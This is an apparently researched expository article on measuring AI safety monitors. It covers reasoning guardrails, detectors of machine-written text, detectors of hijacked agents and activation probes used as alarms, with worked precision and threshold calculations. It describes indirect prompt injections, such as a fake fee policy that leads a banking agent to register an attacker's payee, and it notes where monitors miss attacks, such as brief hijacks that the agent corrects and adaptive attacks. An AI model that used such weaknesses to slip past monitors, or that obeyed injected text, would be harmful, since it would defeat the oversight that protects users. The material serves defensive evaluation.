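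Reasoning lowered recall more consistently in the safety tests than in the hallucination tests. For both QwQ-32B and the trained Llama model, it lowered recall at 1% on all nine safety test sets. The hallucination averages depend heavily on one test set, HaluEval, which has about two thirds of the answers. If all six hallucination test sets counted equally, QwQ-32B's recall would be 28.8% with reasoning and 29.7% without, and DeepSeek-R1 would do very slightly better with reasoning. The title of the 2025 preprint, *Reasoning's Razor*, included the claim that reasoning "can hurt" recall. The published title drops the "can", but the earlier wording fits the hallucination results better.

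*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found a similar gap between two safety detectors. A small classifier that gives only a verdict had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 83, and a larger model that reasons had about 82. But at a 1% false positive rate, the classifier's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning model's was 10.1%. The two detectors differ in size and design, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Na made a fairer comparison by training one Llama model with and without reasoning. Both versions had an F1 score of about 81.4, but Na did not report their recall at a 1% false positive rate.

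### Does overconfidence explain the lost recall?

Chegini and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Without reasoning, the trained Llama model gave many texts scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including many it misclassified. With reasoning, it gave most texts scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this by interrupting the reasoning after each token and asking the model for a verdict. One harmless prompt requested a script for a YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model first gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, then wrote about scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and ended at 99%. The average probability across all the false positives also climbed steadily.

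That average is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes only harmless texts that the model ended up judging unsafe. Their scores had to end above 0.5, so if they started low, the average would rise even if reasoning lowered other harmless texts' scores just as often. Na used a probe on a reasoning model's activations and found no such rise. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

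As Na points out, recall at a fixed false positive rate, like AUC, depends only on the ranking, so overconfidence also can't lower it by itself. If reasoning inflated the scores but kept their order, an operator could raise the threshold and get the same recall. Reasoning must therefore change the order near the top of the ranking or create ties there. Chegini and colleagues' plots for QwQ-32B fit this explanation. With reasoning, more harmless texts get extremely high scores, so the threshold must rise to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and fewer harmful texts reach it.

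More precisely than in their explanation, confident mistakes lower recall when there are more of them than the operator can tolerate. With reasoning, the trained Llama model judged 15.3% of harmless texts unsafe. To get down to 1%, an operator needs a threshold that excludes about 14 in 15 of those mistakes, but many of them have almost the maximum score. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers after reasoning, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifier Qwen3Guard has high average precision even though it makes many confident mistakes, which also suggests that overconfidence need not ruin a ranking.

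Ties between scores are easiest to see when a model states its confidence in words. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and used that number as the score. Without reasoning, its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on five of the nine safety test sets. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and if more than 1% of harmless texts get the highest score, the only threshold that meets the limit flags nothing. Overall, though, the stated numbers ranked the texts much as the token probabilities did, with a correlation of 0.86.

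Token probabilities can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning detector's scores were at 0 or 1. If rounding caused some of those ties, recording the scores as log-odds might recover some of the lost ranking without extra computation. Neither Na nor Chegini and colleagues report comparing log-odds with probabilities.

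### Better prompts and combined scores

Chegini and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. When they told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning on the ToxicChat safety test set rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Asking Llama-8B to list reasons on both sides helped less, raising its recall on another safety test set from 15.9% to about 21%. Its recall without reasoning was 44.0%.

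How much reasoning lowers recall depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In the experiment on stated confidence, which used a different prompt, QwQ-32B's average recall from token probabilities was 16.8% with reasoning, twice the figure in the table above. Without reasoning, it was 30.6%, nearly the same as in the table.

Their main remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On hallucination, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 58.0%, better than either mode alone, with an accuracy of 86.0%. On safety, they report the average for the five ordinary chat models. It beat the score without reasoning in three of them, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did worse in the other two, including Qwen-32B, whose recall fell from 36.1% to 33.0%.

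An operator who combines the scores has to generate the reasoning as well as the direct answer. Na timed a reasoning detector at about 10 seconds per verdict, and a somewhat smaller one that doesn't reason at 0.07 seconds. For a safety detector with a strict limit on false alarms, the results give little reason to accept the extra time.

### Detectors of machine-written text

AUC can also hide differences between detectors of machine-written text, where the positive class is text that a language model wrote. False alarms matter here because they may lead a teacher to accuse an honest student of cheating. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) compared seven detectors, using 87,500 human documents in seven styles, from news to Amazon reviews, and paraphrases of them by seven language models.

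Ayoobi and colleagues propose a weighted AUC, in which low false positive rates count for more. The weight halves with every 5 percentage points:

weight at false positive rate f ∝ 2^(−f / 0.05)

A detector that scores at random has an ordinary AUC of 50% but a weighted AUC of about 7%. These are the results for five of the detectors on text from a Qwen model. The last two columns are explained below.

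| Detector | AUC | Weighted AUC | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.7% | 76.2% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Binoculars | 85.5% | 35.2% | 42.5% | 14.9% |
| Radar | 83.7% | 50.7% | 21.1% | 10.7% |
| Log-Likelihood | 66.0% | 18.0% | 42.6% | 7.7% |
| Rank | 59.3% | 18.1% | 16.0% | 2.9% |

Binoculars and Radar have nearly equal AUCs, but Radar is far better when the AUC is weighted towards low false positive rates. Log-Likelihood has a clearly higher AUC than Rank, but their weighted AUCs are practically the same.

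Weighted AUC is still an average over many thresholds. Half of its weight lies above a false positive rate of 5%, and only about 13% lies below 1%. In the constructed example, it is about 0.61 for detector A and 0.54 for detector B, so it would still rank A higher. But B catches more failures at a false positive rate of 1%, so for an operator who needs that rate, comparing recall there would correctly rank B higher.

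The stability column addresses something that recall at a fixed rate leaves out. An operator sets one threshold and then meets text in many styles from many models. For each style or model, Ayoobi and colleagues find the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate, and note the false positive rate there. They take the standard deviation σ of those rates and compute

stability = 2^(−σ / 0.1)

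combined score = average weighted AUC × stability

Stability is 1 if the rates are all equal and 0.5 if their standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Because the combined score is a product, a high AUC can't make up for poor stability. On Reddit posts, Binoculars had the highest AUC of the seven detectors and the lowest combined score.

The aim is sensible, but the formula doesn't test a fixed threshold, because it uses a new one for each style or model. Suppose detector A gave every text in a new style a score one point higher. Its ROC curve would stay the same, and so would its stability. But the threshold that used to give a 1% false positive rate would now give about 9%. A direct test would set the threshold on some styles and report recall and the false positive rate on the others.

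The combined score also depends on how heavily it penalizes instability. It ranks Binoculars above Radar, while weighted AUC ranks Radar higher. If stability fell to 0.5 at a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, Radar would narrowly lead on the combined score, by 23.3% to 22.9%. An operator would learn more from seeing the score's two parts separately.

Neither study shows that reversals like these are common. Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven detectors of machine-written text, only Binoculars and Radar change order by more than 0.3 percentage points on the Qwen text when weighted AUC replaces AUC. Chegini and colleagues found many more disagreements, but their 19 comparisons reuse the same test sets and all concern one change, adding reasoning. An operator choosing between two unrelated detectors can't infer from either study how likely AUC is to rank the worse one higher.

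## Detectors of hijacked agents when 2% of sessions are attacked

To pay bills or book travel, an agent reads emails, web pages and invoices written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack agent hijacking in its technical blog post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

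A hijacked agent can do harm only by calling tools, so a record of those calls may reveal the attack. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that score this record after a session ends and send suspicious sessions to an analyst. They wanted to know how useful the alerts would be if only 1% to 10% of sessions contained a successful hijack.

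### Two benchmarks and eleven earlier evaluations

Most of the results in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) come from a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions generated with a Llama model. In one session, a user asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fee along with a fake policy requiring the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then registers that address as a payment beneficiary.

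The benchmark has 5,536 successful hijacks and 4,000 ordinary sessions. In another 1,500 sessions, the agent sees an injected instruction and refuses it. The last 1,500 are hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks. In one of these, an email agent reads a request to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, runs real agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments and automatically checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs of five models, which gave them 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 sessions without an attack.

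Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that read agent sessions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases in the test sets that also contained normal ones. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure covering all thresholds, such as AUC. Six had no test on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

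### Precision at a 2% attack rate

The simplest detector in the study is a logistic regression on ten features of a session's behaviour, such as the number of different tools used and the length of the text they return. A second version also uses how often the agent called each tool. The third detector is a small neural network that uses the sequence of tool calls as well as the ten features. A fourth uses word frequencies in the session's full text, including any injected instructions. The study also includes AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for checking with a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

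Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the score that 80% of hijacked training sessions reached, without using the test sessions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors that scan text for injections, instead sets the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the same harmless texts it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

The main AgentDrift test had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. The logistic regression with tool counts had an AUC of 0.879. It flagged about 641 of the hijacked sessions and 158 of the harmless ones, so about 80% of its alerts were correct. Its precision at a 2% attack rate follows in four steps:

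1. Divide each count by the size of its class. Recall is 641 / 831, or 77.1%, and the false positive rate is 158 / 825, or 19.2%.
2. Take 1,000 sessions at the new prevalence, which means 20 hijacked and 980 harmless.
3. Apply the two rates. The detector catches 20 × 0.771 = 15.4 hijacks on average and raises 980 × 0.192 = 188 false alarms.
4. Divide the hijacks caught by all alerts. Precision is 15.4 / 203.6, or 7.6%.

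There are 12.2 false alarms for each hijack the detector catches. Here are the results for five detectors, with the last three columns calculated for 1,000 sessions at a 2% attack rate:

| Detector | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 15.9 | 278 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 188 | 7.6% |
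| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 13.6 | 44 | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15.3 | 0 | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 15.4 | 170 | 8.3% |

The sequence model looks much better than the logistic regressions, but its recall of 68.2% is well short of the 80% its threshold was meant to give. It probably overfitted the training sessions, so new hijacks scored lower than the ones it was trained on. For most operators, it would still be the better of the two detectors in the middle of the AUC range. The other, the logistic regression with tool counts, catches about two more hijacks per 1,000 sessions but raises 144 more false alarms. Only the second benchmark makes clear why the word-frequency detector's near-perfect results are misleading.

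A reader can also convert a published precision without knowing recall or the false positive rate, by writing the precision formula in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [recall / false positive rate]

Pinjari and Saint-Germain reported a precision of 77.8% for a simple detector that flagged 460 of 831 hijacked sessions (55.4%) and 131 of 1,050 other sessions (12.5%). If 2% of sessions were attacked, 10,000 sessions would include 200 hijacked ones. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 111 of those and about 1,223 of the other sessions, so its precision would be 8.3%.

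That precision is slightly better than the 7.6% for the logistic regression with tool counts, even though the simple detector's AUC is only 0.734. But precision figures are hard to compare unless recall is similar. The simple detector catches only 55% of hijacks at its stricter threshold, so its higher precision doesn't make it the better detector.

Nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, using a false positive rate that reflects the operator's own harmless traffic. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of injections in text, one detector's precision falls from 89.3% when 10% of the texts contain an injection to 43.1% at 1% and 7.0% at 0.1%.

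### How hard negatives change precision

The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate at the chosen threshold stay the same when prevalence changes. This holds if hijacks are rarer in deployment but the sessions in each class are otherwise like those in the test. It can fail if the mix of sessions within either class changes.

The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. Its overall false positive rate of 19.2% reflects a test set in which hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions, a share that follows from how Pinjari and Saint-Germain built the benchmark. With other mixes, precision at a 2% attack rate would be quite different:

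| Harmless sessions | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Changing the mix of harmless sessions changes precision by a factor of three, even when the detector, threshold and attack rate stay the same. With the original mix, the attack rate would have to rise from 1.0% to 3.2% to have the same effect, so Abbasi and colleagues consider the mix as important as prevalence. A company whose agents spend all day on invoices and audit requests could have many more harmless sessions that resemble attacks than one whose agents search the web.

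The test set behind these figures excludes failed attacks, 21.8% of which the detector flagged. If most injections fail in practice, sessions with failed attacks could easily outnumber successful hijacks. An operator would have to decide whether an alert on a failed attack is a false alarm or a useful warning.

Recall depends on the mix of attacks in the same way. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector caught 88% of the hijacks in which every later step served the attacker, but only 8% of those in which the agent corrected the deviation after a step or two and returned to its task. An attacker who wanted only one payment could make hijacks of the second kind much more common.

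Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long argued about this assumption. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that ROC analysis can't be expected to predict performance at a new prevalence if a class contains relevant subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the problem mainly affects one of two general types of domain, and that the other type also occurs in practice. Hard negatives are the kind of subclass Webb and Ting described. An operator can largely correct for them by measuring the false positive rate for each kind of harmless session and weighting each rate by how common that kind is locally.

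### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

Precision at one threshold doesn't describe a detector's whole ranking. To summarize the ranking at a low attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues convert precision at every threshold and then average the results. They start at the highest score and lower the threshold step by step. Whenever recall increases, they multiply the increase by the converted precision at that threshold, and they add up the products:

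weighted average precision = Σ (increase in recall) × (precision at that threshold, converted to the chosen prevalence)

Suppose a detector ranks four sessions, from highest to lowest score, as a hijack, a harmless session, a hijack and a harmless session. Flagging only the top session gives 50% recall with no false alarms, so precision is 100% at any attack rate. Flagging the top three gives 100% recall and a 50% false positive rate. At a 2% attack rate, precision is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or 3.9%. Each hijack adds half of the recall, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.039 = 0.52. Without adjusting for the 2% attack rate, the second precision would be two thirds and the average would be 0.83.

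*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) introduced this method and describes it as giving false positives more or less weight, so that precision takes the value it would have at the reference prevalence. In the AgentDrift test, each false alarm counts about 49 times when the reference prevalence is 2%, and precision is again 641 / (641 + 49.4 × 158) = 7.6%.

A simpler approach is to delete hijacked sessions until they make up 2% of the test set. But with 825 harmless sessions, that would leave only 17 of the 831 hijacks. Siblini and colleagues compared the two approaches on credit card fraud and found that random deletion, averaged over many repetitions, gave almost the same values as the formula. A single random deletion is much noisier. Abbasi and colleagues used deletion in an earlier version of their study, where the confidence interval for the logistic regression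 with tool counts was about 2.5 times wider.

At a 2% attack rate, weighted average precision is 0.232 for that detector and 0.382 for the sequence model, which ranks them in the same order as AUC. But the two metrics rank another pair of detectors differently. AlignmentCheck has a higher AUC than the behaviour-only regression (0.856 vs 0.830) but a lower weighted average precision (0.089 vs 0.152). AlignmentCheck also has higher precision at the training threshold (8.3% vs 5.4%), so the regression must do better at stricter thresholds, where a detector catches fewer hijacks. An operator who can check only a few alerts might therefore prefer the regression, while one who wants to catch over three quarters of hijacks would prefer AlignmentCheck.

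The choice of reference prevalence can also affect these rankings. On four datasets where positives made up less than 1% of cases, Siblini and colleagues found that calibrating average precision to equal classes produced rankings closer to AUC's than to those of ordinary average precision. They advise choosing a reference close to the real prevalence to preserve the original measure. Researchers disagree about whether average precision is generally better than AUC for rare events, and Abbasi and colleagues report both.

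### New tools and a new benchmark

Every tool in the main test had appeared in training, but companies regularly give their agents new ones. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a random share of tool names at test time. With every name visible, the sequence model had an AUC of 0.936, the regression with tool counts 0.879 and the behaviour-only regression 0.830. With every name hidden, the order reversed, because the sequence model fell to 0.674 and the regression with tool counts to 0.787, while the behaviour-only regression stayed at 0.830. The order changed when about half the tool calls were to known tools.

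The sequence model's false positive rate grew even faster, from 4.5% to 73.7% at its original threshold. The model represents every unknown tool with the same input, which never occurred in training, so its response to that input was largely arbitrary. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the "unknown" input during training mostly solved the problem. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.943 with every tool known and 0.794 with none known, and its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate can also mislead if the test has no new tools, so this reversal isn't specifically a fault of AUC.

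The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did even worse on AgentDojo, where all their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as random guessing. The word-frequency detector's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.520, and it flagged no AgentDojo sessions at its training threshold. It had learned the different templates used to generate each category of AgentDrift session. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions but in fewer than 5% of hijacked ones.

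The same detector reached an AUC of 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, but again for the wrong reason. Five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in none of the sessions without an attack. They also occurred in 94.7% of sessions where the attack failed, so a detector that relies on them detects mostly attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

AlignmentCheck did carry over to AgentDojo. It needs no training on either benchmark and reads only the user's request and the agent's actions, not the text that tools return. With an open Llama model, its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Its own decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks suspicious, caught 90.0% of hijacks and flagged 17.3% of sessions without an attack. At a 2% attack rate, the rule would catch 18 hijacks and raise about 170 false alarms per 1,000 sessions, a precision of 9.6%.

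With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, AlignmentCheck had nearly the same AUC, 0.934, but it flagged only 3.8% of the sessions without an attack. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was 32.0%, more than three times the Llama version's. That estimate is based on about 15 false alarms, and its 95% interval is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and its precision was 5.4%, lower than the Llama version's. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be optimistic.

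### Seven recommendations and their limits

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating such a detector should:

1. Report AUC together with weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with confidence intervals.
2. Describe the mix of harmless sessions behind each precision figure, and report the false positive rate for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
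3. Report what share of test calls use tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Fix thresholds without test data, check how they perform on each test set, and train the detector to handle missing tool names if new tools are likely.
5. Include a simple detector that reads the text, to reveal whether surface wording separates the classes, and test cues that an attacker can change.
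6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test the same detector within that benchmark, and explain how failed attacks are labelled.
7. Evaluate ready-made monitors in the same way, including their own decision rules at a stated attack rate.

The sixth recommendation helps explain why a detector failed to transfer. If the detector does badly on AgentDojo even when trained there, its features are too weak for that benchmark. If it does well when trained there, as the word-frequency detector did, the transfer failed because of what it learned from AgentDrift.

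Abbasi and colleagues limit their claims to their own detectors, one reimplementation of a published design, and the AlignmentCheck prompt, which they ran without the other parts of Meta's security system. They don't claim that the published detectors in their audit would perform as badly. Apart from the AlignmentCheck tests, most of their analyses repeat earlier ones, so they already knew roughly what the results would be. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. CAISI's experience with agents suggests that this could matter, because new attacks designed for one model raised the hijacking success rate in AgentDojo's office environment from 11% to 81%.

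### No false alarms among 115 harmless messages

The first recommendation is to report confidence intervals, which matter most when a detector raises no false alarms in a test. Its calculated precision is then 100% at every prevalence, however small the test was. The word-frequency detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so Abbasi and colleagues used the upper confidence limit of its false positive rate, about 0.4%, and calculated a precision of at least 77% at a 2% attack rate.

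Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, also uses the lower confidence limit of recall. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and paid for the work, but Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

In the category for payment fraud, the service flagged 101 of 119 harmful English messages and none of 115 harmless ones. Its measured recall is 84.9%, with a 95% interval from 77.4% to 90.2%. When a test has no false positives among n harmless cases, the upper limit of the interval Tuzhykov used (the Wilson interval) is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. With 115 messages, that comes to 3.2%. If 1% of messages are harmful, the cautious precision is

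(0.01 × 0.774) / (0.01 × 0.774 + 0.99 × 0.0323) = 0.0077 / 0.0397, or 19.5%

The data therefore fit both a service whose alerts are nearly always right and one whose alerts are wrong four times in five. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, since using the measured recall instead of its lower limit would raise the cautious precision only to 21%. Tuzhykov would have needed almost 490 harmless messages without a false alarm to raise it to 50% while still using the lower limit for recall.

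One flagged message can greatly change the ordinary estimate of precision. In the romance scam category, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages in the first run and one of the same messages in the second. That raised the measured false positive rate from zero to 0.8% and lowered the estimated precision at 1% prevalence from 100% to about 50%. The cautious estimate from the first run was 20.0%, already below the second run's ordinary estimate.

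The cautious figure accounts only for sampling error in the two rates, so it may not hold for a different mix of messages. Language models wrote all the messages, and Tuzhykov had them make most of the harmless ones resemble harmful ones, which probably makes the measured false positive rate higher than it would be in ordinary conversations. The measured recall may also be too high, because synthetic messages can be easier to classify than real ones. Across all categories, the service caught 94% and 90% of the harmful messages written by the two main language models, but only 19 of 28 (68%) written by a third.

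## Activation monitors as alarms for agents

The hijack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested read a session after it ends. A probe can score an agent while it is still working, early enough to stop a payment. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examined whether probes that rank cases well also work as alarms, which need a threshold chosen in advance and a limit on false alarms.

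### Four tests with locked thresholds

| Test | Event to detect | When the monitor gives its score | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A user's input is high-stakes | On reading the input | One input |
| LASR | A Llama model refuses a request | Before the first word of the reply | One request |
| AgentDojo | An agent carries out an injected instruction | Just after the agent reads the injected text | One attack on one user task, attempted ten times |
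| ST-WebAgentBench | An agent fails a task in customer-management software | Before each browser action | One task template, with all runs based on it |

A refusal or a high-stakes question isn't a failure, but the monitors treat it as the positive class in the same way.

In each test, Gao compared a monitor that reads only visible text, a probe on the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The visible-text monitor used word statistics and, in every test except Models Under Pressure, predictions from a larger language model.

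Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, chose thresholds on a second and locked them before testing on a third. One threshold was meant to keep the false positive rate below 5% and the other below 10%, both with 95% confidence. For the two agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the whole procedure before generating any test data. Gao had already seen earlier results for the other two benchmarks, so the results on those are somewhat weaker evidence.

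### High AUCs and lower recall

| Test and monitor | AUC | Recall at the 5% limit | Actual false positive rate | Recall at the 10% limit | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the request | 0.922 per attempt | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
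| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

At the 5% limit, the monitor in the third row caught none of the 38 cases that included a successful hijack, despite its AUC of 0.922. Gao had required at least 40 such cases before running the test. The shortage matters little here, because even if there had been two more cases and the monitor had caught both, its recall would have been only 5%.

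A bigger problem is that the AUC in this row is calculated on single attempts, while recall is calculated on whole cases of up to ten attempts. Gao left this monitor out of a chart for that reason, although the abstract puts the two figures side by side. The other AgentDojo monitors have per-case AUCs of only about 0.80, so their low recall at the 5% limit is less surprising.

The results for Models Under Pressure are also better than they look. The joint monitor caught 64.2% of positives at a false positive rate of 0.7%, because its threshold was much stricter than the 5% limit required. That recall is higher than its AUC would suggest, since a detector with the same AUC would catch only about 48% of positives at that rate if scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread.

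Gao had set a target of 80% recall at both limits, and no monitor reached it. Gao describes the target as a rule for this project, not a general standard. An operator with no other way to catch failures might find 64% recall useful with so few false alarms.

### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and one false alarm can be enough to interrupt it. Suppose a probe has a false positive rate of 5% per step, and a harmless task has ten steps with independent alarms. The chance of no alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is

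1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The rate depends heavily on the number of steps:

| Independent steps | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Steps in the same task tend to resemble one another, so their alarms are rarely independent. If the probe raised false alarms at every step of a few tasks and never in the others, 5% of tasks would have a false alarm, the same as the rate per step. If no two false alarms fell in the same task, the rate for ten-step tasks would be 50%. The AUC and false positive rate calculated over single steps are the same in both cases. As Gao points out, testing more steps doesn't help unless the researcher records which task each step belongs to.

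To keep the false positive rate at 5% per task over ten independent steps, an operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step. For detector A in the constructed example, this would reduce recall per step from 64% to about 29%. Recall per task would fall less if a failure continued over several steps, because the detector would have several chances to catch it.

A simple solution is to set the threshold using the highest score from each task. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do the equivalent for generated text and conversations. They flag the whole sequence if any step raises an alarm, and define the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences flagged.

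Evaluators of agent monitors also have to decide what counts as one task. Gao's AgentDojo test combines ten attempts into one case to imitate a system that may retry. An alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm, and an alarm on any successful hijack counts as a catch. Of the 82 cases, 31 included both safe attempts and successful hijacks, so they counted towards both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate.

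Gao also recalculated the results using only the first attempt at each case and reset the thresholds to match. At the 5% limit, the visible-text monitor caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases (36%) on first attempts, compared with 2 of 38 (5%) when all ten attempts counted. These numbers are small, but an operator whose agents try each task once shouldn't rely on the ten-attempt results.

### How many non-failures a threshold needs

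To set a threshold with a guarantee, an operator needs non-failures that were not used to train the monitor. Gao's method takes the highest score among the safe attempts in each case, sorts these scores and uses one of them as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the threshold. The strictest threshold available is the highest of these scores.

Even that threshold can be too low. Imagine the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases would exceed. If every case in the operator's sample happens to fall below it, the highest score in the sample does too, and the true false positive rate is above 5%. Each case falls below it with probability 0.95, so m independent cases all do so with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

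0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent non-failures. If α is the limit on the false positive rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, the general formula is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The minimum grows quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Non-failures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
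| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao does not claim that the formula is new. Tong, Feng and Li (2018) had already addressed the same problem, for uses such as disease diagnosis and spam detection, in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*.

With a 5% limit on false alarms, 59 non-failures are enough to set the threshold only at the highest non-failure score. Using the second-highest score takes 93. Models Under Pressure had 69, so Gao had to use the highest score, which on average only 1 in 70 new harmless cases (1.4%) would exceed. This is why the monitor raised so few false alarms and missed more positives than the limit required. LASR had 372 non-failures, so Gao could use the 12th-highest score, which on average 3.2% of new harmless cases would exceed.

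ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 scores for setting the threshold. With the threshold at the highest of them, the true false positive rate has an 8.9% chance (0.9²³) of exceeding 10% and a 31% chance of exceeding 5%. Gao's procedure accepts at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target rate, so it set no threshold and the monitor abstained, raising no alarms. The monitor's measured false positive rate would have been zero, which could easily have passed for an excellent result next to an AUC of 0.874. Gao rightly declined to report it as a success.

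The monitor had to abstain only because Gao wanted a strong guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker one, which limits the false positive rate on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest score among m non-failures, a new harmless case exceeds it with an average probability of 1 / (m + 1). A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 non-failures, so 23 would have been enough. But with 23, about three in ten operators who set the threshold this way could have a true false positive rate above 5% without knowing it.

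Adding more non-failures doesn't make a poor detector useful. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a method that uses the same formula for both classes and declines to classify anything if either class is too small. Even with enough cases, the method's checks can fail if the scores don't separate the classes well. Gao likewise found that setting aside more LASR cases for choosing thresholds did not bring the monitor up to the target recall.

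### Thresholds that didn't carry over to new tasks

AgentDojo had 100 harmless cases for choosing thresholds, enough for both false-alarm limits. For the 10% limit, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which about 5% of new harmless cases should exceed on average. The 95% upper confidence bound on that rate was 8.9%.

In the test, the last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the joint and visible-text monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). If both sets of cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Several attacks can share a user task, so the true probability may be higher, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain the result.

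Gao used different user tasks for choosing the thresholds and for testing. The harmless test cases probably tended to score higher than the harmless cases used to choose the thresholds, as might also happen when a company gives its agents new work. AUC can't reveal such a shift, because it stays the same if every score rises equally.

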